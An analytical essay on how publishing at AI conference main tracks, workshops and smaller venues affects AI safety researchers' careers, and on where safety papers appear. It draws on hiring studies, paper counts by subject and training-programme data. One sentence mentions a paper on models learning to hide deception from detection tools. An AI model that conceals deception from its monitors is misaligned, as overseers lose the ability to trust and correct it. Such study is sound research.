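The other assumption is that enough rejected authors resemble the accepted ones, but not many did. When Miserocchi and colleagues instead tried to pair each accepted author with a different rejected author, they found only 1,263 pairs. The main comparison must therefore give much of its weight to a fairly small number of rejected authors with good reviews.

The method is plausible because conference decisions near the borderline are partly luck. In 2014 NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers, and each rejected about 60% of the papers that the other accepted. If ICLR was similarly inconsistent, many of its rejected authors could easily have been accepted.

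Acceptance raised an author's chance of working for one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to report having a full-time job, so the result probably doesn't come from successful people updating their profiles more often.

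The list of six firms leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so a safety researcher who went to either to work on alignment would not count as having moved to a top firm.

Five years after taking such a job, researchers at the six firms published about 57% fewer conference papers a year than expected from the trend among new tenure-track faculty. Anyone who later wanted to return to a university might have few recent papers to show a hiring committee.

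### Tenure-track jobs

The tenure-track results cover 728 women and 2,354 men, all students or postdocs. The table gives the estimated effect of an ICLR acceptance in percentage points.

| Group | Job | Year of the conference | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Tenure-track | +4 | +7 after one and two years |
| Men | Tenure-track | no gain | no gain |
| Women | One of the six firms | +2.8 | between −3 and +2 |
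| Men | One of the six firms | +1.8 | +9.4 after three years |

An ICLR paper seems to have helped women get university jobs and men get jobs at large firms. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain the result for women. Women with an accepted paper may also have wanted university jobs more than men did. Job histories can't distinguish between these explanations.

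A gain of 7 percentage points is large when only about 15% of recent PhD graduates are on the tenure track after three years, but the estimate is very uncertain. Miserocchi and colleagues plot error bars but don't print the standard errors, so only a rough calculation is possible. The unweighted version of their analysis has 218 accepted women and 423 rejected women, so 7 points is about 15 of the accepted women. If around 15% of each group got tenure-track jobs, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and weighting usually widens it. The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

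The evidence for a difference between women and men is even weaker. Finding an effect in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and Miserocchi and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

The result for men also doesn't show that hiring committees ignored their ICLR papers. An acceptance might have brought someone offers from both a university and Google, but the data would show only the job they took. Learning how committees value a paper would require data on who got interviews and offers.

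### Why this doesn't compare venues

The ICLR study compares acceptance with rejection at one main track. It doesn't sort rejected authors by what they did with their papers next, so a candidate can't use it to decide between a main track and a workshop, FAccT, AIES or SaTML.

Many researchers whose papers were rejected probably published them elsewhere. *If At First You Don't Succeed…*, machine learning researcher Bastian Rieck's list of conference submissions and their outcomes, includes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2018 and ICLR accepted for 2019. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other venues, including 72 at AAAI's main conference, 33 at ICML and 13 at ICLR.

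A newer study, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), found that far fewer rejected papers reappeared. Of 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025, 71.2% never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. The studies used different searches, and the most recently rejected papers had little time to reappear. Still, thousands of the rejected papers did come out somewhere.

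The ICLR study's estimate averages over rejected authors who did different things with their papers. Some published the same paper at ICML six months later, so they also have a main-track paper, and counting them as rejected makes main-track papers look less valuable than they are. Others presented the paper only at a workshop, which provides the comparison that safety researchers want. The rest gave up on the paper. Nobody knows how many authors were in each group.

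The study also covers researchers who first submitted to ICLR by 2020, before SaTML existed and before NeurIPS had hosted the ML Safety Workshop. Their job histories end in 2023. Miserocchi and colleagues didn't separate safety papers from other AI papers, so a department that now wants to hire in AI safety might behave quite differently.

### Co-authors and the value of meeting people

A conference can help someone's career through the people they meet there, even if their paper counts for little. The closest evidence on faculty hiring concerns co-authors. In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tried to predict which of 1,974 computer scientists who got their first US tenure-track job between 2010 and 2020 went to a top-10 department.

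Their models used up to three kinds of information from before the hire:

- the rank of the department where the person did their PhD
- publication counts, such as the number of papers, the share as first author and the number written with professors
- the person's position in a network of computer science faculty, in which two people are linked if they have written a paper together

They developed the models on people hired up to 2017 and tested them on those hired from 2018 to 2020. Adding the network improved the average prediction score by about 10% over publication counts alone, 8% over PhD rank alone and 7% over the two combined. These are relative improvements in the score, not increases in a candidate's chance of getting a top job. Random guessing scores 0.222 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best model scored 0.424 without the network and 0.458 with it, so most of what decides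 these placements remained unexplained.

The network was not much use on its own, with a best score of 0.334 compared with 0.406 for publication counts. It helped most in identifying people hired by top-10 departments, and the benefit faded as Dies and colleagues widened the target to the top 20 and beyond. They think co-authors partly stand in for the people who write a candidate's recommendation letters or speak for them informally. That would make sense at the top departments, where many applicants have excellent records.

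Another explanation is that the network partly reflects where people publish. The publication counts ignore venue, so an indexed workshop paper counts as much as a NeurIPS main-track paper. If people with well-placed co-authors also publish in stronger venues, the venues may account for some of the network's apparent value. Dies and colleagues suggest that future work include measures of publication quality and conference participation, which could test this. They also caution that their results are predictive, not causal. Everyone in their data got a faculty job, so the study can't show whether connections help people get hired.

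The study makes it plausible that a workshop can help a safety researcher's career beyond adding a line to their CV. A student who meets a future co-author at a poster session, or someone who will write them a recommendation letter, may gain more from that meeting than from the workshop paper. But the study's network includes only people who wrote papers together, so it can't show how many of them met at a workshop or how many useful acquaintances never led to a paper.

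Miserocchi and colleagues have more direct evidence about meetings, though it concerns hiring by companies. Firms that sponsor ICLR have booths there and often hold recruiting events. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about 1 percentage point more likely to be working for one of that year's sponsors within a year, not counting the six large firms that sponsor almost every year. Acceptance had no such effect on jobs at firms that sponsored the conference the year before or after. This suggests that contact at the conference itself led to a few jobs.

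Workshop authors who travel to the conference can visit the same booths as main-conference authors. An author whose paper is placed in the virtual tier of ICML's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop can list it on a CV but doesn't get that opportunity. Meeting the lawyers and social scientists at FAccT and AIES may help more with getting a job at a policy or information school than in a machine learning group.

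### The records of people who got interviews and jobs

Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, examined the publication records of 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave job talks at a top-30 computer science department in 2024–2025. To compare fields, Luo converted their papers into "ICLR points". One point is the average effort behind one paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Luo estimated effort from the number of professors in a field and the number of papers at its leading conferences. A paper at a leading security conference is worth 3.15 points, because security professors each publish fewer such papers. The conversion assumes that professors in every field put in the same effort per year, which is hard to check.

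The median AI candidate had 5.1 points from first-author papers and 11.7 points in total, roughly equivalent to five first-author papers at the big machine learning conferences and seven more with someone else as first author. A safety researcher with one main-track paper and a dozen workshop papers would have been far below the median on this measure.

But Luo's measure can't show whether workshop papers helped anyone, because it counts only 64 conferences from CSRankings, and those don't include FAccT, AIES, SaTML or any workshop. A paper on attacking language models would earn 3.15 points at USENIX Security, one of the leading security conferences, and none at SaTML. Luo acknowledges the problem, citing a candidate with several papers at COLT, a learning theory conference also missing from Luo's list. The sample also leaves out applicants who didn't get an interview.

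Older research doesn't separate venues either. In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016), Way, Larremore and Clauset collected the publications of 2,528 computer science faculty from dblp, which includes journal, conference and workshop papers. They measured each person's productivity as their total number of publications up to a year after starting as an assistant professor, adjusted for differences between subfields. This total can't show whether hiring committees valued some papers more than others.

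Public biographies of new faculty name venues. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. His biography there mentions three workshop honours: a best paper award from the ML Safety Workshop, a runner-up prize from BioSafeGenAI and a spotlight at GenLaw. It also lists a finalist distinction from the journal TMLR, a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute and work on the *International AI Safety Report*. A policy school might have cared more about the residency and the report. The biography shows that workshop prizes are respectable enough to mention after the hire, but it doesn't show that they helped him get the job.

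A computing department's announcement treats a workshop prize similarly. The University of Georgia's *fall 2026 new faculty members* introduces a machine learning researcher, who doesn't specialise in safety, by naming NeurIPS, ICLR and four other major conferences where he has published. It mentions a workshop only among his honours, as "Best Paper at NeurIPS GLFrontiers", without the word "workshop", so a reader who didn't recognise the name could take it for a main-track award.

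The main problem is that the biographies leave out unsuccessful applicants, and collecting more biographies would not solve it. Suppose eight out of ten new safety faculty have workshop papers, and so do eight out of ten rejected applicants. Workshop papers would then not distinguish the people committees hire from those they reject. Universities don't publish the CVs of people they turn down, and few academics list their failures as openly as Rieck does.

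### Separating the venue from the paper

Even with every applicant's CV, it would be hard to know whether publishing at a venue had helped them get a job. Better papers are more likely to get into a main track, so their authors might get better jobs even if hiring committees never looked at venue names.

Venue and quality don't match perfectly, so researchers could find many papers of similar quality that ended up in different venues. Cortes and Lawrence found that the most cited paper NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted. A paper by Qi and colleagues won a best paper award at ICLR 2025 after NeurIPS had rejected it, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should publish refutations. The Qi paper's senior author said that its key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions. In *Catalyst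 Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, rejected ICLR papers that reappeared looked statistically similar to accepted ones, although those that reappeared are probably better than the typical rejected paper.

The cleanest test would be an experiment in which researchers ask professors who serve on hiring committees to rate applications that are identical except for the venue of one paper. For each professor, the researchers would randomly list that paper as a NeurIPS main-track paper, a NeurIPS workshop paper, a FAccT, AIES or SaTML paper, or a preprint. Any average difference in the ratings would come from the venue's name, and the researchers could compare machine learning groups with information and policy schools. However, professors may read a made-up application more carefully than a real one when they have hundreds to review. The experiment also wouldn't measure other ways a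 venue helps its authors, such as helping them find readers or meet people.

To measure those benefits, researchers would have to follow real careers. NeurIPS could again have two committees review the same papers. When the committees disagreed, a lottery could assign the paper to the main track or a suitable workshop, so that the two groups of papers would be equally good on average. Researchers would then track the authors' interviews, offers and jobs for several years, and record whether the workshop papers later appeared elsewhere.

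Such a study would need about 2,400 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 15% to 18% in the share with tenure-track jobs. Two committees would disagree on far too few safety papers in any one year, so the study would have to cover machine learning as a whole or run for a long time.

For SaTML, an easier version may be possible without a lottery, because SaTML already holds the reviews that some of its papers received at other conferences. With the authors' permission, researchers could use the ICLR study's weighting method to compare the later jobs of people whose SaTML papers NeurIPS had narrowly rejected with those of people whose papers NeurIPS had narrowly accepted. People who chose SaTML after a rejection might still differ from those who tried ICML next, but the comparison would at least be between two venues.

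## Where safety papers are published

The low career weight of workshop papers is a problem for the whole field if safety researchers publish mostly in workshops and at small conferences. It is mainly a problem for beginners and people in a few subjects if most safety papers reach main tracks. There is a decent count of safety papers in the main tracks, but nobody seems to have made a comparable one for workshops.

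### Safety papers in the main tracks

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety papers | Safety share of acceptances | All acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
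| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the number of accepted papers rose about 4.5-fold, and the number of safety papers rose more than 80-fold. Nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Someone who comes up for tenure in 2026 probably started around 2020, when the three conferences accepted 26 safety papers in total. Some of the senior people who write tenure letters may have formed their view of the field then.

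The main tracks also publish more safety research than FAccT and AIES. In 2025 the main tracks accepted 744 safety papers, while FAccT and AIES accepted 456 papers on all subjects, many of which the analysis would not have classified as safety. SaTML doesn't publish its totals, but it would have had to accept almost 300 papers for the three conferences together to match the main tracks, which is unlikely for a conference in its third year. So the premise looks wrong for the small conferences, at least under the analysis's narrow definition of safety.

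### How a language model sorted the papers

The classifier was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model. It read each paper's title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning research on frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper. Anyone can look up the model's reasoning for a given paper, but the write-up doesn't report how often the model agreed with human readers.

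Even a low error rate could matter a lot, because safety papers are rare. If the model wrongly classified 1% of the other 53,500 or so papers as safety papers, those errors would make up almost a quarter of the 2,328 it counted. The early years are somewhat reassuring, since the model found only nine safety papers among 2,701 in 2019 and so can't have wrongly added more than 0.3% of that year's papers. But recent abstracts are probably harder to classify, because many ordinary papers on language models mention alignment or safety in passing.

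I would expect the border between the classes to matter more than random mistakes.

According to the analysis, that border is fuzzy. A paper on why chatbots invent facts belongs under truthfulness, and one on bias in a hiring model belongs under fairness. But the second would suit FAccT, and some researchers would call both safety papers. Under a broad definition of safety, the main tracks' share would be higher than 8.3%.

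The definition of a safety paper may also exaggerate the growth. In 2019, machine learning conferences were already publishing plenty of research on tricking image classifiers, a core subject at SaTML, and the count of nine safety papers must exclude most of it. A paper on a similar attack against a chatbot would probably count as safety in 2025. Some researchers may therefore have become safety researchers in the count by switching to language models, while working on much the same problem.

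### Which subjects get in

The table shows 13 of the 17 subjects. The other four are multi-agent safety (45 papers), agent foundations (27), strategy and forecasting (8) and biological risk (3).

| Subject | What it involves | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | working out what goes on inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | making models withstand hostile inputs | 298 |
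| Red-teaming | attacking models to find their failures | 286 |
| Safeguards | blocking harmful use or output | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | testing for abilities that could do serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | watching models for bad behaviour | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | models that mislead their overseers | 34 |
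| Policy and governance | rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 9 |
| Model organisms | models deliberately trained to show a flaw | 5 |
| AI welfare | whether AI systems' interests matter morally | 2 |

The first six subjects account for 89% of the papers. The low counts for control and model organisms could be largely due to labeling, rather than to reviewers disliking these subjects. Each paper gets only one subject, so a control paper that tests a monitor may appear under monitoring, and a paper that trains a deceptive model to study it may appear under scheming.

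Control and model organisms are also young subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring also started from near zero during these years and are now several times as common. Authors may send some work elsewhere. A policy researcher has good reasons to prefer AIES or a law review. Some safety research may also not interest academics, as a reader suggested in a comment on an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, citing the organisation Palisade's work as an example.

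ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so running the same classifier on them would help to separate these explanations. If ICLR had accepted 4 of 15 control papers, that would be close to its usual acceptance rate, and the shortage would come from authors submitting few of them. If it had accepted 4 of 60, reviewers would be the more likely cause.

Interpretability has the most main-track papers of any safety subject, so for now an interpretability researcher who has only workshop papers will find it harder to blame the main tracks for that than a control researcher will. People still use workshops when they have access to main tracks, and one interpretability workshop received 801 submissions in 2026.

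### Who writes the main-track papers

The same analysis searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were backed by a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would keep the 2026 share below 20%.

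The analysis doesn't include affiliations for the other 804 papers. Most of their authors presumably work at universities or at companies that don't specialise in safety, and those at universities face the same hiring and tenure committees as everyone else in machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of safety research, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers in the analysis, but a professor with one of its grants still needs tenure.

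The main-track count is therefore only a limited test of the premise. The 999 papers in 2026 show that safety research can get into main tracks, but other researchers could have written hundreds of them. The people who identify most strongly with the field, such as those at dedicated safety organisations, could still be publishing most of their work in workshops and blog posts.

### What happens to workshop papers

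Workshop papers and main-track papers are often versions of the same work. Matthew Jagielski, in *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, describes three common patterns, based on machine learning privacy and security:

1. Authors present preliminary work at a workshop and later submit a full version to a conference. Jagielski considers this the most common pattern.
2. The workshop paper goes no further. Conferences may keep rejecting it, another group may publish the idea first, or authors in industry may decide that a full version isn't worth the time.
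3. Authors have already submitted the full paper to a conference, or had it accepted, and present a shorter version at a workshop to reach a particular community.

For years, it can be unclear whether a workshop paper will be followed by a full version. Jagielski has a 2020 workshop paper whose full version was still not online when the page was written. Another of Jagielski's workshop papers never got a full version because ChatGPT came out and the paper would have needed more experiments to interest conference reviewers. That could happen to good work in a fast-moving area.

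Before judging a workshop paper, an evaluator should check whether a fuller version exists.

Nobody seems to have measured how many workshop papers later reach a main track, either in safety or in machine learning generally. The closest figures are for papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* found 427 of them in other venues, which was 63% of the rejected papers it could trace but only 34% of all the rejected papers. A rate for workshop papers would also depend on whether untraced papers were counted, and it could easily be quite different from these, because many workshop papers are unfinished when they are accepted.

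The 93 papers accepted by the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop would be a good place to start. That year, the workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, which excludes many cases of the third pattern, and authors have since had two years to publish full versions. Searching by title alone would miss some of those versions. The LessWrong analysis couldn't retrieve the full text of 45 ICML 2026 safety papers because their titles had changed so much between submission and the final version.

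### Papers from training programmes

Many newcomers write their first safety paper in a training programme, and some programmes track what their participants publish. The best data come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per round with experienced mentors. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 106 respondents came from rounds that also had application data. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported for each round.

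| Rounds | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top-tier conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 6.1 | 43 | 34 (79%) | 20 (47%) |
| 7.0 to 8.1 | 63 | 34 (54%) | 15 (24%) |
| All | 106 | 68 (64%) | 35 (33%) |

The reader who commented on *Transformer* also claimed that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. The survey doesn't support this, although the earlier rounds come close. MATS (2026) warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, so its figures are best read as an upper bound. But the survey counted missing answers as "no", which lowers the figures, and people in the later rounds had little time to get a paper accepted. Alumni reported their own papers, and some may have counted a NeurIPS workshop as a top-tier conference.

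A separate publication tracker doesn't depend on who answers a survey. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 215 of 382 fellows (56%) from rounds 5.0 to 9.0 had at least one publication. The share is 69% without round 9.0, whose fellows had only about six months to publish. The tracker doesn't separate main-track papers from workshop papers or preprints.

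In a June 2026 notice on the mailing list DMANET (2026), MATS said its participants had produced more than 200 papers. The LessWrong analysis found 48 main-track papers led by MATS, more than for any other organisation it tracked. That is just under a quarter of 200, which gives a rough idea of the split. The true share could be higher, because the 48 exclude papers credited mainly to another organisation, or lower, because the total could be well above 200.

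Older MATS reports don't clearly separate these categories. MATS surveyed 72 early alumni and found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as LessWrong posts. In a review of the 2024 extension phase, in which 36 fellows continued their projects for four months, MATS reports that about 75% published something, though only 18 people took part in the follow-up. The summary gives 57% as the share of those who published whose work a conference accepted, which would be 43% of the whole group, but the main text gives 57% as the share of the whole group with a peer-reviewed paper. MATS doesn't specify in either place how many of the papers were in workshops.

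Smaller programmes sometimes give more detail about where their papers are accepted. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, had all five of its 2024 papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops. A year later, it reported that NeurIPS had accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 group, and its latest call for applications lists three papers in the 2025 main conference, including one chosen for a talk. This suggests that a short programme can produce main-track papers, though one good year with so few papers doesn't establish a trend.

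Apart Research, which recruits researchers through weekend hackathons, listed 22 peer-reviewed publications from 105 fellows in November 2025. Over the previous few months, its teams had one paper accepted in the NeurIPS main track and four in NeurIPS workshops. Its alumni had at least two papers accepted in each. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* reports that most projects lead to "published papers or preprints", but doesn't break them down by venue.

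These programmes publish such figures partly to attract applicants and donors, so they have a reason to emphasise their best results. Even so, workshop papers make up a large part of what they report. The premise seems to fit people entering the field better than it fits safety research as a whole.

### The missing totals

Safety workshops at ICML 2026 could plausibly have accepted as many papers as the main track accepted on safety. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, according to UBC Computer Science (2026), which leaves about 6,600 of the two conferences' combined 11,979 for ICML. If 8.3% of those were about safety, the ICML main track had roughly 550 safety papers. Five ICML workshops had titles that clearly concerned safety, so they would have needed to accept an average of 110 papers each to match it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone accepted more than 200, but the comparison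 can't be settled without totals for the other four.

Adding up acceptances would also count some papers more than once. The van der Schaar Lab (2026), a machine learning group, had one paper on checking the work of AI agents accepted at four ICLR workshops. Papers that appear in both a workshop and a main track would need to be counted separately, because they belong to both sides of the comparison.

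| Total needed | Available? |
|---|---|
| Safety papers accepted in main tracks | Yes, from one classifier and under a narrow definition |
| Different safety papers accepted in workshops | No |
| Workshop papers that also appear in a main track | No |
| Safety papers submitted to main tracks, including rejected ones | Not counted, though ICLR's are public |
| Safety preprints and posts that appear in neither | No complete count |

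Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues papers and blog posts together. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a paper database whose creator was still working out how to include forum posts.

A comparison would also need a baseline from the rest of machine learning, where the ratio of workshop to main-track papers varies a lot between institutions. UBC's computer science department had 9 main-track and 12 workshop papers at ICLR 2026, and announced them together as 21 papers at a top conference. MCML (2026) had 33 main-track and 7 workshop papers at the same conference. Mila (2025), an AI institute in Quebec, had more than 40 main-track and almost 50 workshop papers at ICML 2025. A safety group with slightly more workshop papers than main-track papers would therefore not be unusual.

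The workshop total should be the easiest to produce. NeurIPS workshops manage their papers on OpenReview, so the same classifier could process the titles and abstracts of accepted papers once someone removed the duplicates.

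## Why safety researchers choose these venues

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative group of safety researchers about why they choose particular venues, and counts of papers show only where the research ends up. Organisers describe what they hope to offer, and some researchers have explained their choices to journalists or argued about them online. These accounts show which reasons are plausible, but not how common each one is.

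### Speed

Authors hear back fastest from workshops. The table shows the scheduled time from submission to decision. It uses dates from NeurIPS, ICML's reviewing schedule and list of meeting dates, FAccT, AIES, SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* and ICLR 2027. All dates are in 2026 except SaTML's, because its 2026 meeting took submissions the previous autumn.

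| Venue | Papers due | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML workshops | April 24 (suggested) | May 15 | 21 |
| NeurIPS workshops | August 29 (suggested) | September 29 | 31 |
| FAccT, first decision | January 13 | March 2 | 48 |
| AIES | May 21 | July 16 | 56 |
| SaTML | September 24, 2025 | December 10, 2025 | 77 |
| ICLR 2027 main track | September 16 | December 9 | 84 |
| FAccT, after revision | January 13 | April 8 | 85 |
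| ICML main track | January 28 | April 30 | 92 |
| NeurIPS main track | May 6 | September 24 | 141 |

FAccT's program chairs sent the last decisions on April 15, a week late, which made the wait 92 days, the same as ICML's. Two-thirds of accepted FAccT papers went through the revision round. SaTML planned to reject its weakest papers after 35 days, early enough for researchers to submit them elsewhere.

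Authors also have to wait for a deadline. If a result is ready on July 1, its author hears from a NeurIPS workshop by September 29, after 90 days, and from ICLR on December 9, after 161 days. A rejection makes the wait much longer. NeurIPS announced its 2026 decisions eight days after ICLR's deadline, so the next of the three big conferences open to a rejected paper is ICML. ICML's website lists a submission deadline of January 22, 2027 and schedules decisions for May 3. An author who submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 and was then accepted by ICML would have waited 362 days. Authors who get poor NeurIPS reviews in July can shorten the wait by withdrawing the paper and sending it to ICLR.

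Some safety researchers think even the shorter waits are too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complains in Celia Ford's Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in frontier AI. ICML and ICLR do take about three months, but AIES takes less than two and workshops take about one.

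Researchers can share their work faster by posting a preprint than by submitting to a workshop. ICML lets them do this even while a paper is under review, as long as they don't advertise the preprint as an ICML submission. Workshops also take longer to provide an audience than to make a decision. A paper submitted to a NeurIPS workshop on August 29 reaches an audience there on December 11 at the earliest. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose a workshop mainly for researchers who need an acceptance soon, such as for an upcoming application.

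### Feedback from people who know the subject

Researchers can present a half-finished project at a workshop to find its flaws before they submit the full paper. NeurIPS wants workshops to serve this purpose. Someone who presents at an ICML workshop in July has about two months to improve the paper before ICLR's deadline, and someone who presents at a NeurIPS workshop in December has about six weeks before ICML's.

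How much feedback researchers get depends on the workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues say that past workshop proposals, some with a dozen or more invited speakers, often left too little time for discussion. They ask organisers to leave more room for posters, contributed talks and open discussion. Written reviews may not make up for a crowded programme, because many of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's reviews in 2026 appeared to be partly AI-written.

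Main-track submissions also get feedback, even when they are rejected. NeurIPS sent out its main-track reviews on July 22, 77 days after the deadline. That is slow, but main-track reviewers have to decide whether a paper is finished, so they may look harder for missing experiments. In return, authors have to do more reviewing. ICML requires at least one qualified author of each paper to serve as a reviewer, with some exceptions, and can reject the paper if that person reviews badly.

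Specialist reviewers are a better reason to choose a workshop or a smaller conference. A reviewer at an interpretability workshop will probably know the earlier methods and can concentrate on whether the new one works. FAccT tries to get the same benefit across several disciplines. In 2026 it assigned papers using reviewers' preferences, the subject areas of papers and reviewers, and reviewers' past publications. The process doesn't always work, and misunderstandings between fields were one reason FAccT introduced the revision round. In 2026, some authors were also confused when area chairs rejected papers that reviewers had scored well.

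Specialists can also share blind spots. Ford reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, who often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. A workshop reviewer who learned the subject from the same blog posts as the author could easily miss the reinvention, while a language-processing researcher reviewing for a main track might spot it at once. Ford also quotes a paper that warns of groupthink in research on scheming, because a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming.

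These objections are strongest when only specialists ever review the work. An author who submits to a workshop and then to a conference's main track gets criticism from both specialists and other reviewers.

### Room for policy and conceptual work

Some safety papers contain no experiment or theorem. ICML expects reproducible experiments, sound theoretical analysis or both, so a paper on who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm would be hard to publish in its main track. AIES explicitly welcomes normative and critical work, and asks authors to write for readers from several disciplines. FAccT's 2026 chairs, who have done interdisciplinary research themselves, wrote that they knew how hard such work was to publish in leading venues.

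NeurIPS and ICML have made some room for such work by accepting position papers, which they review separately from ordinary papers. An author with an argument about how companies should test their models can now submit it to a well-known conference. But the NeurIPS position-paper track has the same 141-day wait as the main track, and an interview study or a close reading of a statute isn't really a position paper. AIES or FAccT may be the most demanding computing venue that would consider that kind of research, so choosing one of them doesn't show that the author was avoiding competition.

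### Meeting people and paying for the trip

On July 6, 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI held an alignment workshop in Seoul alongside ICML. Nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations attended. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the day, describes talks by researchers from OpenAI, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan, among others. A student who went to ICML only to show a workshop poster would have had many potential collaborators and employers in the same city that week.

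Researchers also don't have to choose between main-track papers and the safety community. At the meeting, for example, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented a paper on how models learn to hide deception from the tools meant to detect it. The paper had received an honourable mention among ICML's outstanding papers.

An accepted paper can also help someone attend the conference, because many universities and employers will pay for people to present but not just to attend. A workshop paper is a relatively easy way to qualify. It is hard to know how often this is the real reason for submitting, since few people would put it in writing.

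AIES's *CALL FOR PAPERS (STUDENTS)* describes a competitive programme that offers doctoral students financial support, mentoring by senior scholars and a chance to present their research, whether or not they have submitted a paper to the main track. A student who is accepted can get help paying for the trip, meet the AIES community and save the full paper for another venue.

Workshops are least useful to people who can't travel. An ICML main-track paper can appear in the proceedings even if its author stays home, but a workshop author who stays home misses most of the benefit. NeurIPS workshops were spread over three continents in 2026, so the best one for a London researcher's paper may have been in Australia. Authors notified on September 29 had 73 days to get a visa for the earliest workshops.

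### Keeping the right to publish the full paper

Researchers can present a paper at a workshop without proceedings and still submit the full version to the main track at ICML or ICLR. If the workshop publishes proceedings, AIES considers an extended version only if it has substantial new content. FAccT and AIES also let authors publish only an abstract so that they can still submit the full paper to a journal, and FAccT is keeping this option for 2027.

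This is a good reason to prefer a workshop to an archival conference while a project is unfinished, but not to prefer a workshop to a preprint, which leaves researchers just as free to publish the full paper later. That freedom only helps those who eventually write the full paper, and some never do.

Journals offer another way to combine formal publication with a conference audience. TMLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accept papers year-round, so researchers who dislike conference deadlines can get thorough review without them. In 2026, NeurIPS invited presentations of 88 journal papers at its main conference, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). That is a small number compared with the roughly 5,300 papers in the 2025 main track, so researchers can't count on an invitation.

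### Papers or posts

These reasons apply only to researchers who want to publish in academic venues, and many safety researchers doubt that it is worth the trouble. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has urged safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine learning venues. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, which Transformer summarises, he listed three reasons they gave for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

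Krueger didn't find this convincing. He argued that people who talk only to their colleagues can't benefit from outsiders' expertise, that machine learning researchers were becoming much more interested in safety, and that anyone who doesn't know how to write a paper can learn or hire help. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders might have to make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. He also suspected that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to go through them to work on the subject. That suspicion is weaker than the rest of the argument, because much of the work is on public forums where anyone can read it.

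The main objection to publishing at these venues is the time it takes. Someone who can write a paper for machine learning researchers can also write them a blog post without safety jargon, in far less time. Many conference papers get few readers, so the post may reach as many of the right people. If preparing papers for peer review halved the amount of research someone did, or pushed them toward topics that reviewers like, the field could easily lose more than it gained. Safety researchers at universities have to publish papers anyway, so others can leave it to them to bring good ideas from the forums into the academic literature.

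Krueger's side can answer part of this well by pointing out that much of a paper's benefit goes to strangers who build on it. An author can therefore correctly decide that writing a paper isn't worth their own time even when it would be worth it for the field. Authors may also overrate work that no hostile reviewer has read. Progress that looks real on a forum sometimes repeats an older result from another field.

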